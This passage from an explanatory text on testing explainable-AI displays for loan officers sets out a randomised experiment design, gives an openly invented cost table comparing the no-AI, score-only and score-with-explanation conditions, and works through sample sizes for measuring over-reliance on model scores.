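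A team can use technical scores to discard clearly unfaithful methods before testing the rest with officers. It should not adopt 70% as a pass mark, because that figure measures overlap in an artificial task and other measures of faithfulness use different scales. The simulated AI was also always right, and every group had a heat map, so the experiment cannot show whether a badly placed heat map is worse than none. The apartment-price study also found that being able to predict a model's answer does not guarantee a better decision.

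### A minimal test

For the loan officers' display, a minimal test would have five parts:

1. The people who will use the display take part, working on real past applications under their usual time limits.
2. The model is wrong about as often as it is at work, and the share of borrowers who default is realistic too.
3. The bank assigns files at random to three conditions: no AI, the score alone, and the score with the explanation.
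4. It counts loans that officers approve and that default separately from loans that they refuse and that borrowers would have repaid. For each mistake, it records whether the officer followed the model or overruled it.
5. Before the test, it fixes the cost of each mistake and decides how large a saving would justify the explanation.

The score-only condition is the easiest to leave out. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe an experiment by Lundberg and colleagues in which five anaesthetists did better with a model and SHAP explanations than with neither. No group had only the model, so nobody could tell whether the explanations had helped. The no-AI condition matters too, because the fraud analysts in the first study were most accurate without the score.

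If enough officers are available, a fourth condition could show them random or irrelevant explanations, as Amarasinghe and colleagues did. If these help as much as the real explanation, the benefit does not come from the real explanation's information about the model. The results for random highlights in the hotel-review experiment raised this suspicion.

The bank should count loans that default separately from refusals of good borrowers, as invented results for 1,000 files per condition show. As in the earlier loan example, each default costs $3,000 and each refusal of a good borrower costs $1,000.

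| | No AI | Score alone | Score and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, then defaulted | 60 | 45 | 30 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 90 | 70 | 100 |
| All mistakes | 150 | 115 | 130 |
| Cost | $270,000 | $205,000 | $190,000 |

The explanation leads to more mistakes than the score alone but costs the bank less. Applicants might see this differently, because 30 more good borrowers lose their loans. The bank should decide before the test whether to include harm to applicants in its costs.

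Measuring over-reliance takes many files, because only those with a wrong score count. Suppose the model is wrong 15% of the time, and the bank wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance from 50% to 40%. The standard formula gives about 385 wrong scores per condition, which requires about 2,570 files per condition. Three conditions at five minutes a file would take roughly 640 hours, or 32 hours for each of 20 officers. The bank would actually need more files than this, because decisions by the same officer tend to be alike. Detecting a fall from 50% to 30% would take about a quarter as many files.

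Using files where half of the scores are wrong would cut the testing work by 70%. But officers would soon notice and trust the scores less than they usually do, so the result might not apply to their normal work. A bank that cannot run the full test could look only for large effects and keep the simpler display if it finds none.

Unlike a test with skin photographs, a test with loans also has to leave out everyone whom earlier officers refused, because the bank doesn't know whether they would have repaid. Explanations may make the most difference in those cases. Since repayment depends partly on chance, the bank should compare total losses over many files instead of judging officers on individual loans.

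Once the display is in use, Dhar and colleagues recommend recording when people consult explanations and letting them report confusing ones. These records can show that officers have stopped opening the linked documents, which would defeat the purpose of this design. When the vendor retrains the model, the bank should rerun the technical checks. If the model's error rate or the factors it relies on have changed much, the bank should also repeat the test with officers.
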